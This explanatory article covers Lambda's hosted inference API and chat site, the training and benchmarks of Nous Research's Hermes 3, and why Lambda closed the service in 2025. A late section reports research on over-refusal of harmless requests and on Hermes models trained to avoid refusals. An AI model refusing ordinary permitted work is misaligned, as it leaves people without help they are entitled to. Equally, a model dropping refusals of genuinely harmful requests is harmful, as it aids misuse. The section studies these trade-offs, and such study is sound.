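# Lambda as a host of open-weight models: the Inference API, Lambda Chat and Hermes 3

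## What Lambda offered: models, prices and terms

Lambda, formerly Lambda Labs, is a San Francisco company that rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI. It is unrelated to AWS Lambda, an Amazon product. When VentureBeat profiled the company in December 2024, it was twelve years old and its customers were mostly researchers and firms that build and train models. Dina (2026), in *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO*, reported that Lambda was in talks to raise as much as $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more, ahead of a stock market listing in 2027. Earlier that month, in *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor* (2026), Dina described Nvidia as Lambda's investor, supplier and largest customer.

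From August 2024 to September 2025, Lambda also hosted AI models, running them on its own machines and letting other people use them over the internet through a programming interface and a chat site. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone may download their weights (the billions of numbers adjusted during training) under a licence that may set conditions. Lambda opened the service with Hermes 3, which the AI group Nous Research had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1, that is, training it further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour.

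### Why a downloadable model still needs a host

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but people pay to use one on someone else's computer mostly because of memory. Inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, is fast enough to be usable only if the machine can hold all the model's weights in GPU memory at once.

Small models can run on a personal computer. In *Nous Hermes 3*, Willison (2024), a software developer, gave instructions for doing this with the 8-billion-parameter version, using a compressed file of 4.58 GB. Willison pointed readers to Lambda for the 405-billion-parameter version because it was "very hard to run on a consumer device".

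Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in BF16, a number format that uses two bytes per parameter, so the model's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 GB. A typical server for running large models in 2024 had eight Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in all, which is 170 GB too little. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes splitting the model across 16 GPUs in two machines. Because data moves more slowly between machines than within one, Meta's engineers divided the model into successive stages and ran one on each machine. Dell Technologies' *Running Llama 3.1 405B models on Dell PowerEdge XE9680* also advised customers to use two servers.

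The alternative is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits at some risk to accuracy. FP8 uses one byte per parameter, so the weights shrink to 405 GB and fit on one eight-GPU server with 235 GB to spare. Four-bit weights would take about 203 GB, according to the table in Collabnix's *Llama 3.1 405B 70B 8B with multilinguality and long context*, and would still need three H100s.

These figures cover the weights alone. The software also needs memory, as does the text being processed, which takes up more as it gets longer. Models read and write text in tokens, units often the size of a short word or part of one. DigitalOcean's *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct FP8*, a ready-made installation of Hermes 3 405B on eight H100s, limits input to 20,928 tokens. Lambda advertised the same model with room for 131,000 tokens, so DigitalOcean's limit may be a cautious setting rather than a hardware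 limit.

Either way, running the largest Hermes 3 comfortably required at least a whole server of expensive chips, which makes no sense for a person with a few questions or a company with light traffic. A host can share that server among many customers, usually through a serverless API, which lets them call the model from their own programs and pay per token without renting a machine.

### From a free trial to a paid catalogue

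In August 2024, Lambda's *Unveiling Hermes 3* announced a Chat Completions API for programmers and a website, Lambda Chat, for everyone else, both free "for a limited time". Quantization to FP8 had roughly halved the memory and disk space the 405B model needed, so it ran on a single server. The free period lasted at least into November, when Willison found that Lambda was hosting "quite a few models" free for anyone with an API key.

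The paid service, now named the Lambda Inference API, followed on 13 December 2024, the date of insideHPC's *Lambda Launches Inference API* (2024). Lambda's price list had eleven models: six of Meta's Llama models, including one reworked by Nvidia, three sizes of Hermes 3, a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Liquid AI's LFM-40B. VentureBeat printed a slightly different list, which already included a small DeepSeek coding model.

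DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became much more prominent in the catalogue after it released the open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025. By the time Lambda announced a $480 million funding round early that year, it was describing Lambda Chat as a site "which hosts DeepSeek-R1 and many other open source models". Lambda later added DeepSeek's V3-0324 and the May 2025 update of R1, which it announced in *DeepSeek-R1-0528*. During 2025 it also added Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which accept images as well as text, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The API's final documentation lists twelve models, still including all three sizes of Hermes 3.

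In December 2024 Lambda also promised image generation, video generation and a cheaper batch service for jobs that could wait overnight. The API documentation from the service's last weeks covers none of these. Lambda did add reasoning models and image input.

To use the API, a developer generated a key on Lambda's website, picked a model and sent text to one of two endpoints, the addresses to which a program sends its requests. One endpoint took a single string of text and continued it, while the other took a list of messages and returned the next turn of the conversation. Both followed the format of OpenAI's API closely enough that Lambda called its service a "drop-in replacement", and its sample code loaded OpenAI's own Python library. A developer could move an existing program to Lambda, or away from it, by changing only the key, the web address and the name of the model. Third-party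 tools made this even easier. LiteLLM connects to many hosts, and its instructions, *Lambda AI*, show that a developer selects Lambda by putting a short prefix before the model's name.

Lambda set no rate limits. Robert Brooks, Lambda's vice president of revenue, told VentureBeat that customers could scale "to trillions of tokens", which was a claim about capacity rather than evidence of how much they used.

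Lambda divided its catalogue into two classes. At launch it described "Core" models as "selected for stability and long-term support", while "Sandbox" models were newer and would change more often. The only Core models were the 8B, 70B and 405B sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and every Hermes 3 model was Sandbox. Lambda made a stronger promise in its Lambda Chat documentation of August 2025, writing that Core models "will remain available".

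Lambda did not keep the promise for long. By 20 August 2025, a little over eight months after launch, it had marked two of the three original Core models, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, for removal. The only substitute it recommended for Llama 3.1 405B was Hermes 3 405B. The two models are the same size and share a base, but Nous Research had trained its version to behave differently, so a business that had tested its product on Meta's model would have had to test it again. Lambda shut down the whole API about a month later.

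Lambda could also change the model behind an endpoint without the customer doing anything. According to Lambda's *DeepSeek R1*, requests to the original R1 endpoint went to R1-0528 once the update was available. The newer model did better on benchmarks but used more tokens, which could raise bills for customers paying per token. In Lambda's published figures, it averaged about 23,000 tokens per question on a 2025 mathematics competition, up from 12,000.

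### What it cost, and whether it was the cheapest

Most of the evidence on the service is Lambda's own writing. That is good enough for the catalogue, the prices and the terms, because these were offers to customers, who could compare them with what they received. Still, Lambda's pricing page gives the cost of one token at a tenth of the true figure, and the chat documentation lists Hermes 3 405B as a "mixture of experts", a design that its base model, Llama 3.1, does not use. The documents do not cover the number of users, the service's uptime or whether it made money.

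The table compares the December 2024 prices with those on Lambda's page *The Lowest Cost AI Inference Anywhere* as of 9 March 2025. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, before sales tax.

| Model | December 2024, input and output | March 2025, input | March 2025, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Hermes 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
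| LFM-40B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Hermes 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Hermes 3 405B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Hermes 3 cost the same as the Llama model of its size, so customers paid nothing extra for Nous Research's work.

By March, Lambda had cut the price of its 405B models by 11%. For most of the others, it had replaced a single rate with a lower one for input (the text a customer sends) and a higher one for output (the text the model writes), so some customers could pay more than before. With a 70B model, the new rates saved money only if output made up less than about 44% of the tokens. For the Qwen coding model the threshold was about 22%, which a program that writes a lot of code could easily exceed. Lambda had also moved Llama 3.2 3B from BF16 to FP8, so part of that model's saving came with lower precision.

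For most uses the sums were tiny in any case. In its launch post Lambda sent about 80% of the *Odyssey* to Llama 3.3 70B and asked for a summary. The request came to 120,724 tokens, and at $0.20 per million:

120,724 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.20 = $0.024

Lambda rounded this to two cents. The same request, nearly all of it input, would have cost about 1.5 cents at the March rates and 11 cents on the 405B model in December. The example is less impressive as a demonstration of quality. The model seems to have summarized the last thing it read. The answer Lambda printed deals only with Penelope's prayer and her dream of Ulysses, which come in book 20 of 24, about where the shortened text would have broken off.

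Lambda called all this "the lowest-cost inference anywhere", but that appears to have been wrong for two of the eleven models on the day Lambda published it. A week before the launch, OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several hosts of the same model, had announced price cuts at DeepInfra, a rival host, in *Price Drops and Llama 3.3 70b* (2024). DeepInfra's new price was $0.018 for Llama 3.2 3B, against Lambda's $0.02, and $0.08 for Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, against $0.09. OpenRouter gave only one figure per model, so a higher DeepInfra rate for output could have cancelled the difference.

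Lambda's pricing was more competitive for large models. Data Phoenix reproduced a price chart that Meta had circulated that month, which listed Llama 3.1 405B at $1.00 for input and $1.80 for output. Lambda charged $0.90 for both. Prices had fallen a long way since the model's release in July 2024, when Microsoft charged $5.33 for input and $16.00 for output, according to *Prices Tumble*, a review of that year's price cuts. The review's explanation applies to Lambda too: a company that hosts an open-weight model does not pay to develop it, so it can compete on little besides the cost of running it.

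*Open inference pricing*, a dataset of hosts' prices and speeds, listed sixteen hosts for Llama 3.3 70B in a copy dated 10 March 2025. Lambda and DeepInfra shared the lowest price, $0.12 for input and $0.30 for output, and ten of the other fourteen charged at least double on both. For this model, the data supports Lambda's milder claim that it cost less than half as much as most competitors, but its claim to the lowest price should be "joint lowest". The two companies also charged identical rates for Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 Coder and Nvidia's version of Llama 3.1 70B. One seems to have matched the other's prices, though the dataset doesn't show which. On Llama 3.2 3B, a third host, inference.net, was cheaper than either for any request with more output than input.

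Lambda was also the slowest of the sixteen hosts on Llama 3.3 70B. At 14 tokens per second, it took over a minute to produce a 1,000-token answer. DeepInfra took about half that time at the same price, and Groq, which charged more, took about three seconds. These speeds come from a single snapshot, and on the Qwen coding model Lambda was the faster of the two cheapest hosts. Lambda also let Llama 3.3 70B write up to 131,000 tokens in one answer, while DeepInfra stopped at 8,000. Still, customers who saved money by using Lambda for the most popular models probably had to wait longer for answers.

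Brooks told VentureBeat that the prices were low because Lambda already owned the hardware. Brooks said the company had "literally tens of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs, some of them from older generations, and that inference kept the older ones in use. This is plausible, since running inference on a GPU that no longer attracts customers who train models costs its owner little extra, and the use of older chips would also fit with the slow speeds. But Lambda did not say which chips ran which models, and most of the larger models were in FP8, which Nvidia's GPUs from before 2022 cannot compute in directly. The older chips may have helped mainly with the small models. Lambda also published no costs, so the prices could have reflected cheap hardware or a willingness to lose money for a while to win customers.

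### What happened to users' data

Lambda's terms depended on which service a person used. For the API, Lambda said that it encrypted data in transit, did not retain it and did not use it for training or any other purpose. Brooks had told VentureBeat much the same at the launch.

Lambda Chat worked differently, partly because it had to store conversations to show them to people later. By August 2025 it had a public tier, a free tier with a login and a $10 Pro subscription. Lambda promised to keep Pro subscribers' conversations private, not to train on them, and not to share them with third parties unless the law required it. On the two free tiers, it reserved the right to use conversations, but not uploaded files, in "aggregated, anonymized form" for purposes such as product analytics and research. The terms for those tiers included no promise about training. On every tier, Lambda could track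 activity such as the number and length of messages.

These terms mattered more once DeepSeek's models arrived, because many people wanted to try R1 without sending their questions to a company in China. DeepSeek's privacy policy, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, allows the company to collect users' approximate location from their IP addresses, along with cookies and the payment details of those who prepay. Because R1's weights were open, Lambda could run the model on its own machines. Prompts then went to Lambda, a company under US law, and DeepSeek received nothing. Any effects of DeepSeek's training on the model's answers remained.

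Using Lambda for privacy could also cost less than using DeepSeek's own API. Future AGI's *DeepSeek R1.671b*, a listing that was still online months after the service closed, gives Lambda's price for R1 as $0.80 per million tokens for both input and output. The date of that price is uncertain. DeepSeek charged $0.55 for input and $2.19 for output in March 2025, according to *open inference pricing*. The output price matters more because a reasoning model produces mostly output. At these rates, a 12,000-token answer cost about one cent from Lambda and 2.6 cents from DeepSeek.

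Lambda told API customers in writing that it kept none of their data, but they had no technical means of checking this. A few days after R1's release, the start-up Tinfoil criticized "blind faith in inference providers" in *Running Private DeepSeek R1 with Verifiable Security* (2025) and offered a service whose privacy customers could verify. Tinfoil had a commercial interest in the criticism, but the criticism applied to Lambda as much as to any ordinary host.

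## How Hermes 3 was made and what tests of it show

Nous Research assembled the training data for Hermes 3, trained the model and published the weights. Lambda supplied a GPU cluster for the training and then hosted the model. In *Hermes 3*, its download page for the 405B version, Nous thanks Lambda for access to a "1-Click Cluster", a group of linked servers that Lambda rents out as a unit. Neither company said in its launch material whether Nous paid for the access.

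*Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the fullest account of the work. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, who wrote it, were all at Nous and do not mention Lambda. Press coverage confused the two companies' roles. SiliconANGLE's *Hermes 3, a super-creative version of open-source Llama 3.1 AI model* (2024) credited Lambda's researchers with observations about the model that appear in Nous's launch post, and quoted an analyst who thought both companies had done the training.

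### Data and training

Nous started from the base versions of Llama 3.1. A base model has learned to continue text by training on an enormous sample of writing, but has not yet been trained to hold a conversation. Meta also publishes Instruct versions, which it has trained for conversation and safety. Nous did not use those, so it had no trained-in refusals to remove.

Between March and August 2024, Nous put together about 390 million tokens of example conversations. General instructions made up 61% of the tokens. The rest included 26 million tokens of mathematics, 24 million of role-play and 18 million of code. Some conversations came from existing datasets, and Nous generated more with schemes inspired by Evol-Instruct, a method in which a language model rewrites simple instructions into harder ones. Nous then filtered out badly formatted answers, conversations with missing turns, and refusals.

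Nous has described this dataset inconsistently. In Lambda's announcement, Nous co-founder Teknium called it "fully synthetic" and almost a year in the making. But Nous wrote in its launch post that the responses were "primarily" synthetic, and the dates in the technical report span about six months.

Sources also differ on the size of Hermes 3's training data. Nous Research's *Hermes 4 14B*, the download page for a later model, gives it as 1.2 billion tokens, three times the figure in the Hermes 3 report. Nous may have been counting repeated passes through the same data. The page gives about 60 billion tokens for Hermes 4, while *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 19 billion tokens and a training run of 56 billion, which is also about three passes.

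The main stage of training was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model predicts each next token of an example conversation and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Nous trained the model to predict only the tokens in the responses, about 270 million in total, so that it learned to write answers rather than users' questions.

Nous made four passes through the data, saved a copy of the model after each pass and kept the copy with the best combined score on a set of public benchmarks. This was the fourth copy for the 8B and 405B models and the third for the 70B model. More training improved some of the 70B model's abilities but weakened others. Between the first and fourth passes, its score on IFEval, a test of obeying checkable instructions such as word limits, rose from 76.5 to 86.6, while its average on seven tests of common sense and basic science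 fell from 76.9 to 73.6.

Nous then tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO also uses a frozen copy of the model as a reference to keep the trained model from drifting too far. To save memory, Nous trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

DPO raised the 8B model's score by 2.3 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and by about a point or less on most other tests, but lowered it on one. Nous found almost no benefit for the two larger models, so it released them without DPO.

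### How much computing it took

For the final 405B run, Nous used 16 servers with eight H100 GPUs each. The run took 2,086 GPU-hours, or about 16 hours on all 128 GPUs. The 70B model took 648 GPU-hours and the 8B model took 147, each on 48 GPUs.

The 405B model needed so many GPUs largely because training takes far more memory than inference. Nous found that training required at least seven servers, even with some of the model's parameters kept in the servers' ordinary memory. Nous estimated that keeping them there made training 45% less efficient.

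A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to run the model and four to work out how to change its weights. For four passes through the data, this gives:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (390 × 10⁶) × 4 ≈ 3.8 × 10²¹ operations

The result is consistent with the reported GPU time, because it implies that each GPU performed about 500 trillion operations per second. That is roughly half of an H100's rated maximum, which is high but achievable.

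*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the base model, about 10,000 times as many as Nous used for Hermes 3. Most of the knowledge in Hermes 3 therefore probably came from Meta's training, while Nous mainly changed how the model used it. The small amount of extra computing also helps explain how Nous could release its version of the 405B model within weeks of Meta's.

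### Lambda's announcement and Nous's results

Lambda announced that an "8-node" cluster had powered the work, but Nous reported using 16 servers for the final 405B run. Both figures could be right, because eight servers would have been enough for the two smaller models, which used six, and for early trials of the largest. Nous did not report whose machines it used for the final run, so the source of the other eight is unclear.

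Lambda also wrote that Nous had followed supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide further training. Lambda was describing the 405B model, but according to Nous's report, the released 405B had no preference training of any kind. The description would be roughly right for the 8B model if "RLHF" is used loosely, as it sometimes is, to include methods such as DPO.

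Lambda claimed that Hermes 3 "meets or exceeds" Llama 3.1 Instruct on benchmarks. In Nous's own results, the 405B, 70B and 8B models each beat their Meta counterparts on 9 of 17 tests and lost on the other 8. Which tests they won varied by model size.

Many of the differences were tiny. On OpenBookQA, a science test with 500 questions, Hermes 3 405B scored 0.2 points higher, a difference of one question. The table shows the six tests scored out of 100 on which the 405B models differed by at least two points. The last two columns give Hermes 3's lead or deficit at the smaller sizes.

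| Test | What it contains | Hermes 3 405B | Llama 3.1 405B | Gap at 70B | Gap at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | 69.45 | 66.04 | +2.1 | +3.0 |
| AGIEval | Questions from exams such as the SAT | 61.84 | 58.60 | +7.9 | +0.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 44.84 | 42.66 | −2.4 | −1.3 |
| IFEval | Checkable instructions | 84.87 | 87.09 | −6.0 | −17.9 |
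| MATH, level 5 | The hardest competition problems in the set | 30.85 | 35.98 | −8.4 | −1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult questions from many subjects | 54.14 | 63.51 | −5.7 | −3.7 |

Hermes 3 scored lower than Meta's models on mathematics and MMLU-Pro at every size, so a customer who needed a model for technical work had reason to prefer Meta's. Meta's models also scored higher on IFEval at all three sizes, which is more awkward for Nous because it advertised Hermes 3 as a model that follows instructions exactly. IFEval was the most direct test of instruction-following in the set, though it covers only instructions that a program can check and is weak evidence of how well a model keeps to a character or a tone.

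A small outside test, run through Lambda's free API in August 2024, found the same weakness. NC Bench (2024) prompted Hermes 3 405B to write the opening of a murder mystery with exactly ten words in every sentence, and scored the result at 67%. The first sentence had ten words, but the next two had eleven. The test used a single prompt, so it is much weaker evidence than IFEval.

Nous ran the comparison itself, and it had also used ten of the seventeen tests in choosing which copy of each model to keep. This could have favoured Hermes 3. The 405B model won six of those ten tests and only three of the other seven. The advantage was probably small, though, because Nous had just four copies to choose from.

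Nous tested the 405B models in FP8, the format Lambda used, so the scores may be a little lower than at full precision. However, they better reflect what Lambda's users received. Nous appears to have tested Meta's 405B model in FP8 too, in which case the lower precision does not explain why Hermes 3 lost on so many tests.

On the Hermes 3 download page, Nous Research described the model as "competitive, if not superior", with strengths and weaknesses relative to Llama. This description was closer to the test results than Lambda's. SiliconANGLE made a stronger claim than either, reporting that Hermes 3 had outperformed all open-source models, although the table in Nous's report compares it only with Llama 3.1.

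These scores are now of historical interest. A year later, Hermes 4 405B, which can reason at length before it answers, scored 80.6 on MMLU-Pro, though under a different test set-up.

### The system prompt and the "amnesia" replies

Teknium and colleagues called Hermes 3 "neutrally-aligned", meaning that they had trained it to follow its instructions closely and not to decline requests on moral grounds. They did this because they thought safeguards belonged in the systems around a model. The word "neutral" is debatable, because leaving refusals out of the training data is also a decision about how a model should behave.

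This training made Hermes 3 unusually sensitive to the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation that set out how the model should behave. When the 405B model was instructed in the system prompt to use Shakespearean prose, it counted the letters in "strawberry" in that style. In an example on the download page, the system prompt describes the model as conscious and capable of emotion, and the model introduces itself as conscious when asked who it is.

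When Nous's team gave the 405B model an empty system prompt and asked "Who are you?", it replied that it could not remember anything and described putting its hands to its head. Asked to look around, it described a room with walls and furniture and wrote that it was scared. Nous Research named this "Amnesia Mode" and invited users to investigate. SiliconANGLE reported it as evidence of an "existential crisis", a behaviour that supposedly emerged once a model passed a certain size.

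Nous first wrote that only the 405B model behaved this way. It later corrected its post to say that users had also reproduced the replies in the smaller models, though less often as model size decreased. The behaviour therefore did not depend on crossing a threshold between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

The amnesia replies are more likely to be role-play than signs of a crisis. A language model continues a text in ways that its training has made probable, and Hermes 3's training included millions of tokens of role-play. The replies put physical actions between asterisks, a common convention in online role-play. An empty system prompt gives the model no character to play when it is asked "Who are you?", and a person who wakes up with no memory is a stock figure in fiction who fits that situation well. The model had no head, hands or room, so it invented at least those parts of its account.

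The same model also claimed to be conscious when a system prompt told it that it was. Its statements about itself varied with the prompt, which makes them poor evidence of any inner state.

Nobody appears to have confirmed the role-play explanation by tracing the replies to particular training examples. Nous has since published the Hermes 3 dataset, so researchers could look for similar scenes in it. They could also measure how often the replies occur with different prompts, which Nous did not report in its post.

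### How often Hermes 3 refused

Lambda advertised Hermes 3 as "uncensored", but neither company published a refusal rate at the launch. A useful test has to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Meta tested Llama 3 for both, using hostile prompts for the first and borderline requests that the model could have answered safely for the second.

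The closest thing to an independent test of Hermes 3 came two years after its release. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models, including Hermes 3 70B and 405B, on eight benchmarks covering harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and truthfulness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A model that rarely refuses would thus tend to be more useful for legitimate but sensitive questions and more dangerous when used by someone with bad intentions.

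The paper analyses the models as a group and gives individual results only in its supplementary data, so it does not show where Hermes 3 fell on this scale.

Nous released Hermes 4 in August 2025 and built its own refusal test for it. Teknium and colleagues wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer was a refusal. A model scored points for answering, except in three categories where it scored points for refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. Hermes 4 405B scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering and 43.2 when it did not. Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17.7.

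Nous did not include Hermes 3 among the published scores, but on the Hermes 4 14B page it claimed "extreme improvements" over Hermes 3, especially in lower refusal rates. If that is accurate, Hermes 3 refused considerably more often than its successor, even though Nous had filtered refusals out of Hermes 3's training data. Lambda's "uncensored" is therefore better read as Nous's aim than as a measured result.

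The acknowledgements in the Hermes 4 report do not mention Lambda. Nous thanked other companies, including Chutes and Modal, for sponsoring some of the computing. Hermes 4 405B still used Llama 3.1 as its base, but Nous trained it on about 36 times as many tokens as Hermes 3, counting repeated passes.

Nous has since moved to a smaller model. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, it has 36 billion parameters, is based on Seed-OSS-36B instead of Llama, and roughly matches Hermes 4 70B. Nous trained the model over the internet on Psyche, its network for combining GPUs in different data centres. In February 2026, Nous released *Hermes Agent*, software that carries out tasks on a user's own server.

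## Why the service closed and what happened to its models

### Five weeks from replacement to closure

By 20 August 2025, Lambda was recommending substitutes for eight models it was retiring, including Hermes 3 405B. It addressed this advice to customers with "production workloads", meaning products already in use. All the substitutes were on Lambda's own API, and Lambda shut them down too on 25 September.

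Lambda emailed customers about the closure in early September. The email mentioned Lambda Chat and a "chat API", so some customers asked on the company's forum whether the Inference API would close too. Lambda replied that both would end on 25 September. It gave no reason in that reply or in the short notices on its website.

A few customers complained on the forum. One, who had spent the summer building a service on the API, said Lambda had given half a month's notice. They had left Amazon's cloud to avoid running a whole system just for inference, and objected that Lambda's only suggestion was to rent a machine. They accepted that a company may have to close a service, but expected to be told why. Another customer said they would miss the API's reliable speed, which they had not found at other hosts on OpenRouter. Because only a few customers posted, their complaints are weak evidence of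 how many the closure hurt.

On 20 August, Lambda had either not yet decided to close the API or not told the people who maintained its documentation. Customers who followed the advice could use their new model on Lambda for only five more weeks.

Lambda had once gained customers when another company's service closed abruptly. Lekhi (2025) writes in *Lambda*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary, that Facebook bought the face-recognition company Face.com in June 2012 and shut down its API, stranding more than 45,000 developers. Lambda, then a new company, launched an API that was compatible with Face.com's output and free at first. Within a year it had more than 1,000 active developers. Those developers had to accept a different recognition system, whereas Lambda's customers in 2025 could look for the same open-weight models at other hosts.

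### Why renting a server was a poor substitute

A rented server costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Renting is therefore cheaper than paying per token only above a certain volume:

tokens needed per hour = hourly rent ÷ price per token

WHTop's *Lambda.ai On-demand 8x NVIDIA H100 SXM* (2025), an entry in a directory of hosting companies, gives Lambda's rate on 15 September 2025 as $2.99 per GPU-hour. A server with eight H100s, enough to run Hermes 3 405B in FP8, thus cost $23.92 an hour. Lambda's March 2025 price for the model was $0.80 per million tokens, which gives:

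$23.92 ÷ $0.80 ≈ 30 million tokens per hour, or about 8,300 per second

At the launch price of $0.90, the result is about 27 million tokens per hour, or 7,400 per second.

These totals include input, which a GPU can process much faster than it generates output. If one token in seven is output, roughly the proportion for Hermes 3 405B on OpenRouter in May 2026, the server would have to generate more than 1,100 output tokens per second. At 15 tokens per second for each answer, about 75 people would need to be receiving answers at all times.

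A host can approach that volume by combining the traffic of many customers, whose busy hours differ. This also makes the GPUs more productive, because they have to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token, and one reading can serve many conversations at once.

Lambda's *Build and buy* (2026) gives figures for this effect, using GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model from Z.ai, on 16 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. Raising the number of simultaneous requests from 16 to 128 increased each GPU's output from about 82 tokens per second to about 195, and cut the estimated cost of a 400-token answer from about 1.3 cents to 0.55 cents. But each user received the answer more slowly, at about 30 tokens per second instead of 88.

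A small customer who rents a server alone has no one to share its cost with. A business that used a million tokens a day paid Lambda about 80 cents a day for Hermes 3 405B through the API. Renting the server around the clock would have cost $574 a day, about 700 times as much. Renting it for one hour a day would still have cost 30 times as much as the API, and the business's product would not have worked for the other 23 hours.

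A smaller model cost less to run but hardly changed the break-even volume. Lekhi lists a Lambda machine with one 24 GB A10 GPU, which has room for Hermes 3 8B, at $0.75 an hour. Lambda charged no more than four cents per million tokens for that model, so a customer needed at least 19 million tokens an hour to justify the rent. At $18 a day, more businesses could have afforded a machine they didn't fully use, but they would still have had to install the software, keep it running and deal with failures themselves.

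Whether the API was worth running depended on what else Lambda could do with the server. If the server would otherwise sit idle, even light API traffic brought in some money at little extra cost. Brooks, Lambda's vice president of revenue, made roughly this argument for the service at its launch. If another customer was waiting to rent the server, each hour spent on the API cost Lambda almost $24 in lost rent. The API therefore became harder to justify as demand for Lambda's GPUs grew.

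### Did Lambda close the API to free its GPUs?

In *No side quests for Lambda*, an analysis for the investment research firm Sacra, Asplund (2026) writes that Lambda closed the API and chat site to concentrate its GPUs on multi-year training contracts. Lekhi had suggested a similar motive in October 2025, but only as a likely one. Neither cites a statement from Lambda, so both are inferring the company's reasons, although Asplund writes with more confidence.

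Lekhi also suggests that the change let Lambda "capture more of the value chain", but it seems to have captured less. When Lambda ran models on its own GPUs, it sold both the computing and the service built on it, and after the closure it sold only the computing.

API Evangelist's *Lambda Inference API* (2026), an entry in an independent catalogue of APIs, comes closer to giving an official reason. It says Lambda announced that the API was winding down "in favor of" customers running models themselves on rented GPUs. But the entry describes the API as still winding down in May 2026, eight months after it closed, so it is an unreliable source for what Lambda said.

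Lambda's decision to stop selling workstations and servers in August 2025 is better evidence for Asplund's explanation. Asplund puts that business's revenue at about $100 million in 2024, when Lambda's total revenue was $425 million. Lambda was thus willing to give up nearly a quarter of its revenue to concentrate on renting out GPUs, and the API was the second business it closed in two months.

In September 2025, Mascarenhas and Gardizy reported in The Information's *Nvidia to Pay $1.5 Billion to Rent Back Its Own Chips* that Nvidia had agreed that summer to rent 10,000 of its own chips from Lambda for $1.3 billion over four years. A separate $200 million deal covered 8,000 more. The report relied on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the deals.

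If Nvidia used all 10,000 chips for the full four years, the rent would come to:

$1.3 billion ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $3.71 per GPU-hour

This is about a quarter more than Lambda charged the public for an H100, although the comparison may be unfair because The Information did not name the type of chip. The larger advantage was the size and certainty of the income, about $325 million a year. To take in as much from its 405B models at $0.80 per million tokens, Lambda would have had to sell about 1.1 trillion tokens a day.

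The timing fits Asplund's account, but the number of GPUs involved makes it less convincing. Lambda's final catalogue had twelve models. Even with ten eight-GPU servers for each, which seems generous for the smaller ones, the API would have used only 960 GPUs, about 5% of the number Nvidia agreed to rent. Some of the API's GPUs were probably older chips that a large tenant would not have wanted.

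Lambda may therefore have closed the API less to free GPUs than to free staff or present a simpler business to investors. It was already preparing for a stock market listing at the time. The service may also have attracted too little traffic to pay for itself. Outsiders cannot rule this out because Lambda never published its usage.

### Lambda's turn to large contracts

On 3 November 2025, less than six weeks after the closure, Lambda (2025) announced a multibillion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs over several years. Asplund estimates that Lambda's annualized revenue had reached $760 million by the end of the year, 79% above its 2024 total.

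More contracts followed in 2026. In May, *Lambda wins cloud deal with Hudson River Trading* (Nellis, 2026) reported that the trading firm would rent more than 1,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. The largest deal came at the end of August, when the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay Lambda $35 billion over six years, according to *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), which cited an unnamed source of the news agency AFP. Nvidia was to lease the data centre from its builder, Hut 8, and Lambda was to pay Nvidia for access.

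Contracts like these also make it easier to borrow. In August 2026, Lambda (2026) announced a $926 million loan to buy GPU servers for a single customer, which it described only as "investment-grade", meaning that rating agencies considered it a safe borrower. The servers and the customer's promised payments secure the loan, which Lambda has to repay in full by the end of 2030.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal*, put the loan at $917 million and identified the customer as Nvidia. Stanciuc also reported that Lambda borrowed about $1 billion more later that month to buy chips that Microsoft would lease. Users of a serverless API, by contrast, can leave at any time, so a lender has much less assurance that their payments will cover a loan. Lambda took out these two loans a year after closing the API, so they do not establish why it closed the service, but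 they show how much a company that buys chips with borrowed money can gain from a few large, committed customers.

By September 2026, Lambda had $50 billion of contracted work left to deliver, up from $15 billion in June. These figures come from a letter to investors that The Wall Street Journal reported and the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *輝達投資雲端初創Lambda擬籌40億美元 估值145億美元* summarized in October. The increase equals the reported value of the Anthropic deal, so Anthropic may account for nearly all of it. According to the same article, Lambda was raising up to $4 billion at a valuation of about $14.5 billion, more than twice its valuation in November 2025.

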